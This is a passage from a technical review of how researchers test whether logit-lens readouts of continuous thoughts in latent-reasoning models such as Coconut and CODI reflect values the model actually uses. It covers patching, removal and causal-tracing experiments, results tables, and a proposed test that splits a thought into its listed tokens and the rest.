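The donor and the random vector should have the same length as the original, because a change of length can disturb the model whatever the direction. Averages need particular care. Researchers often average many donors to blur everything except the number they share, but averaging also shortens the vector. If n vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine c, their average has

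√(c + (1 − c)/n)

times that length. For 20 vectors with a cosine of 0.6, this is about 0.79.

These tests are worth running only if the model needs its thoughts for the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this by inserting the closing marker early and recording how many thoughts the model needed before its answer stopped changing. On the logic puzzles PrOntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of theirs. On GSM8k, every model needed some.

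Stopping early shows what a particular model needs, but it doesn't show what a model could learn to do without thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models allow a fairer comparison because they had learned to answer both with and without thoughts. On GSM8k, CODI on GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher with thoughts than when it answered immediately, but CODI on Llama scored 2.4 points lower. Coconut's scores with and without thoughts differed by less than a point. Cywinski and colleagues trained CODI on Llama in the same way and found that thoughts raised its score by 4.9 points. So even for arithmetic, the benefit of the thoughts varies between training runs.

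### The strongest case for the lens

Cywinski and colleagues filled 20 problem templates with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 three-step problems. For patching, they put ten sets of numbers into the templates and replaced one vector at a time with an average over other prompts.

Using averages over other prompts with the same intermediate values didn't change accuracy. Averages over prompts with different values lowered it noticeably, but only at the third and fifth vectors, the two positions where the lens shows those values.

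They then replaced the fifth vector with an average that represented a different second result, and counted how often the model gave the answer predicted from that result. Without patching, the model almost never gave this answer. With patching, it did so significantly more often, whether the donors came from the same template or from others, and much more often than with a random vector. The comparison with a random vector matters because damaging the model produces many wrong answers but should not favour the predicted one.

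The model could still have been combining the thoughts with numbers from the question. To prevent this, Cywinski and colleagues averaged the activations on each prompt over 50 versions with different numbers, which kept the problem's structure but blurred its numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy on intact prompts was 55%. Averaged thoughts from other prompts with the same intermediate values raised accuracy about as much, but those with different values didn't raise it at all. This is the best evidence so far that a number read with the lens can be one the model uses.

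But the same-value donors may share more than their intermediate results. With only ten sets of numbers, most prompts that lead to 8 and 16 probably used the same 3, 5 and 2 in another template. A vector containing the 3 and the 5 would then pass the test as well as one containing their sum. Using donors that reach 8 from 2 and 6 would distinguish these two possibilities.

Cywinski and colleagues point out other limits themselves. The templates always have exactly two intermediate steps, so the researchers knew where to look. The predicted answer appeared in only a modest share of cases, which they attribute to changing a single vector while the question still pointed to the original answer. The intermediate values also had high probabilities when the model answered incorrectly, so a correct readout doesn't mean the rest of the calculation was correct. The final answer doesn't appear in this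 model's readouts, so someone monitoring it with the lens could see 8 and 16 but not the answer it was about to give.

### Removing all the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues removed every thought from their GPT-2 models at test time and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph puzzles (%) | Thoughts removed (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Thoughts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
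| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph puzzles, only the model with the mixed curriculum lost much accuracy. On arithmetic, Coconut lost more than three quarters of its correct answers. Part of that drop may come from testing Coconut in a format it was no longer trained on, rather than from missing intermediate results, because Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately scored 16.5%, more than twice Coconut's 7.7%.

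The mixed-curriculum model did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, even though 42% of its readouts contained a correct intermediate result. This is probably because its training kept returning to the stage in which it writes out the whole solution, so it may do the same when it has no thoughts. Its accuracy without thoughts, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written solutions.

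Removal changes the length of the sequence as well as its content. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used *causal tracing*, which keeps every position in place. They ran the model on one problem (the clean run) and on a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run). Then they ran the partner problem again with some of the clean run's internal states patched in, and measured how far the output moved back towards the clean one:

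indirect effect = 1 − KL(clean ‖ patched) / KL(clean ‖ corrupted)

The score is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean output and 0 if it does nothing. If patching reduces the divergence from 4 to 1, for example, the score is 0.75.

On the graph puzzles, patching the thought positions restored almost nothing, while patching the question's positions restored a lot. On arithmetic, patching single thoughts had small effects, but patching all the thought positions together gave the best recovery of any location in CODI and both Coconut models. The patched thoughts could even influence the answer more than a question with different numbers did. This includes the mixed-curriculum model, which does better without thoughts, so thoughts can influence a model's answer even if the model doesn't need them.

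Such a patch is difficult to interpret as a test of a readout because it replaces the whole state, so the decoded number moves to the other run along with everything else in the vector. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that replacements of this kind locate an important state without identifying which feature in it matters.

### A value that is readable at every thought but mostly used early

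Liang and Pan could compare the lens with patching more closely, because the task in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* has a known state at every step. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes

s₁ = x₁, and then s_t = s_{t−1} × x_t + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50

With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 66 − 50 = 16. The trained CODI model is small, with three layers and six continuous thoughts.

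On these two-step problems, s₂ could be read from all six thoughts. The lens gave it average probabilities of 0.36 to 0.71, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The patching experiment paired prompts that had the same last input but different values of s₂. For example, a partner prompt with the inputs 3, 7 and 5 has s₂ = 22 and the answer 11, so moving its s₂ into the first run should change the answer from 16 to 11.

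In a separate test, they stopped the position that produces the answer from attending to the thoughts and their two markers, except for one position at a time. When they blocked all of these positions, accuracy was 3.8%.

| Position | Answers that changed to the partner's after a swap (%) | Accuracy when the answer could attend only here (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Thought 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
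| Thought 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Thought 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Thought 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Closing marker | 0 | 4 |

At the fifth thought, the lens gives the correct s₂, but replacing it with another value almost never changes the answer. The swap alone doesn't show that the value is usable, but the second column does: the model still answered 47% of problems correctly when the fifth thought was its only source. In an ordinary run, the answer position can also get s₂ from the earlier thoughts, whose stored keys and values the swap leaves unchanged. Swapping the opening marker, by contrast, changes every thought that follows, although the answer position hardly reads the marker itself.

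Patching one position may have a weak effect because the model has another copy of the value at a different position. Patching several positions together, or blocking the others, helps distinguish this case from one where the model can't use the value.

Probes could not recover the last input, x₃, from the thoughts, and patching it there restored no correct answers. It was readable at the answer position, and patching it there after the second layer restored every correct answer. The lens, probe and patching results all suggest that the thoughts supply s₂ and that the model gets x₃ directly from the question.

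With three steps, most training runs still formed both intermediate values. From four steps onwards, only the last one or two were readable, even in problems with 31 steps. This looks like a failure of the lens, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the information about the earlier state disappears. Any multiplier that shares a factor with 50 loses information in this way. Of the 49 possible multipliers, only 20 don't, and in a long problem the average number of steps since the last such loss is

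(20/49) / (1 − 20/49) ≈ 0.7

The model can therefore do well by tracking the last few steps, and the early values are probably missing from the readout because the model hardly needs them.

With a prime divisor such as 41, where no step loses information, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value stopped being readable. Liang and Pan reproduced this contrast in a task without modular arithmetic, where they could choose how many steps lose information. The values stayed readable when they removed CODI's distillation loss, but not when they also removed the training on written solutions, so readability again seems to depend on learning to write solutions.

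### When swapping thoughts changes very little

Several other studies found that models hardly react when their thoughts change. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, exchanged the thoughts of Coconut models between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did the same with written reasoning:

| Model | Coconut accuracy, before and after (%) | Coconut answers changed (%) | Written reasoning accuracy, before and after (%) | Written reasoning answers changed (%) |
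|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9, 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8, 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7, 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2, 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3, 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2, 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4, 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.9 |

They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and do not encode reasoning. That seems right for these models on this test. But they trained the models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that thoughts are rarely necessary, and tested them on questions that depend largely on knowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence about Coconut on arithmetic, where removing the thoughts substantially hurts performance.

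Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. When they averaged the thoughts aligned with each written step and projected the result onto the vocabulary, the top token was correct 38% of the time. They also made small edits to an early thought without changing the vector's length. Turning the vector towards one associated with the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it in the direction that most increased the correct answer's probability changed 24.1%.

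These edits show that an early thought can steer the model, but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on what the thought normally contains, because they are designed to change the answer. Chang and colleagues also transplanted the complete sequence of thoughts from one problem into another. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7%. If the model were using the other problem's plan from the transplanted thoughts, the transplant would probably change more answers than the removal.

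They nevertheless describe the transplant as successful "plan transfer", because 48.3% of cases moved in the donor's direction. If this counts every shift, however small, about half the cases would move that way by chance. The average log-probability of the target answer also changed by only 0.05.

### Vectors the model would never produce

The result of such a test depends heavily on what replaces the thoughts. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves with continuous thoughts and tested it before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing every thought with one fixed vector, or with noise of matched size, made no detectable difference. Removing the thoughts slightly reduced performance. Setting them to zero reduced the share of legal moves from 48% to 1% before reinforcement learning and from 61% to 9% after it.

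Testing only with zeros would have made the thoughts look indispensable. But the fixed vector also had no information about the board, and the model played just as well with it, so the zeros themselves must have caused the collapse. Zero vectors were also the most damaging replacement in Switch. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason about images. Replacing the latent tokens with random noise barely affected the answers, and the only dramatic decline came when near-zero values made one variant repeat itself.

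Less drastic replacements can be off-distribution too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r, with one state at the right-hand edge and another at the top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, including one that shifts states along the difference between two averages, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

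This may be harmless, for instance if the difference lies in directions that later layers ignore. More troublingly, an unnatural vector could activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use but that happens to produce the expected answer. In the team problem, the model might answer 38 after the patch through such a pathway.

With continuous thoughts, even a natural donor can create an unnatural situation. For example, a fifth vector that decodes to 30 contradicts a question and a third vector that lead to 16. Patching in a donor with the same value reveals damage caused by swapping or averaging, but not the effect of this contradiction. It helps to patch in real thoughts as well as averages, and to check that each replacement is no further from the natural thoughts at its position than those thoughts usually are from one another. Blurring the numbers in the question, as Cywinski and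 colleagues did, removes much of the contradiction but makes the states at the question's positions less natural.

### Which part of the thought matters

To look inside a thought, Aswal and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector for many problems. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change affects the loss most. They kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total squared size and called the part of the thought along them h_B. They then rescaled that part and left the rest alone:

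new thought = (h − h_B) + α h_B

On arithmetic, removing h_B (α = 0) lowered accuracy in every model, while removing a random part with the same number of dimensions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the influence is concentrated in h_B. Amplifying the parts was less informative, because large values of α changed about as many answers with random directions as with the selected ones. This would happen if amplifying any vector enough disrupted the model's computation.

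On the graph puzzles, removing h_B had no effect, but in Coconut and the pause-token model, strongly amplifying it changed more answers than the random control did. Those thoughts can therefore influence the answer, although they normally don't. Thoughts on these puzzles also hardly change from step to step. In Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted formula, so a readout that repeats the same tokens six times may be quite accurate. On arithmetic, the thoughts of Coconut and CODI changed between steps, and in CODI the influential directions also turned considerably.

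Aswal and colleagues leave open what these directions mean, so it isn't known whether a vocabulary readout shows them. Their overlap with the listed tokens would be cheap to measure. If the columns of a matrix B are the influential directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the share of a token's unembedding row w that lies along them is

‖Bᵀw‖² / ‖w‖²

If B had 20 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an unrelated row would score about 20/768, or 2.6%. If the top tokens' rows scored far higher, that would suggest that the readout covers directions the model uses. Showing that the model uses those directions for the number a token names would still require an intervention.

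### Splitting a thought into its listed tokens and the rest

The most direct test of a top-k readout would be to feed the model only what the readout lists. Nobody seems to have published this test on Coconut or CODI, so what follows is a proposal.

Put the unembedding rows of the top k tokens into a matrix R. The part of the thought that those rows span is

h_top = Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹R h

and the remainder is h_rest = h − h_top. The first part gives each listed token exactly the score it had before, and the second gives each of them zero. The analyst scales both parts to the length of h, feeds each back in place of the thought, lets the model compute the later thoughts afresh, and compares the answers. In CODI, each part would go through the trained network first, as h does.

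In the four-token example from earlier, the thought was (2, 0, 5), the top token's row was (3, 0, 0.01), and the next layer used only the third coordinate. For k = 1, the first part is approximately (2.02, 0, 0.01) and the remainder is approximately (−0.02, 0, 4.99). After scaling, the next layer receives 0.02 from the first part and 5.39 from the remainder, compared with 5 from the whole thought. The test would therefore show that nearly everything the next layer uses is in the remainder, even though the readout gave the top token a probability of 98%.

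| Part that preserves the answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only the listed tokens | The readout covers what the model needs |
| Only the remainder | The readout may be correct, but the model uses something else |
| Both | The information is duplicated, or the model doesn't need the thought |
| Neither | The model needs both parts, or the split vectors are too unnatural |

Scaling the parts to full length could spoil the comparison. Ten arbitrary directions contain only about 1.3% of the squared length of a random vector in GPT-2, so scaling multiplies that part by nearly nine. The analyst should report how much of the thought each part contains and repeat the test without scaling. It is also better to subtract the average unembedding row first, because the rows may share a large component that doesn't affect the order of the tokens. Splitting only the thought's difference from the mean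 thought at that position, then adding the mean back to both parts, would keep the replacements closer to natural thoughts. As a control, the analyst could use the rows of ten tokens from another problem's readout.

A variant would combine the split with patching. The recipient would keep its own remainder but receive the donor's component along the top tokens of both thoughts. If the team problem's answer then changes from 24 to 38, the decoded part is enough to change the answer. If the answer changes only when the recipient receives the donor's whole vector, the number that matters is probably in a part of the vector that the readout doesn't show.

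A version of this swap already exists for ordinary hidden states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token a direction at each layer. The direction is based on how a state at that layer affects the model's present and later words, averaged over many texts. The paper's patching method exchanges a state's components along two token directions and leaves everything orthogonal to them unchanged. Anthropic reports that these components mediate the model's performance on reasoning tasks despite being smaller than its other representations. A small h_top could therefore matter a great deal, although these experiments used models reading and writing ordinary text rather than continuous thoughts.

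Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, built a reasoning loop on the same directions. At the end of each cycle, their system approximates its state as a weighted combination of token directions, passes on only the weights and discards the remainder. On every benchmark, it matched or beat the best of the other latent methods they tested, without any method-specific training. A loop can evidently reason well while carrying only components that have token labels. Coconut's thoughts might still fail the split test, because Coconut has always had the remainder available. J-CoT also restores its original state for the question at the start of every cycle, and it can use as many tokens as the fit requires, whereas a typical readout stops at ten.
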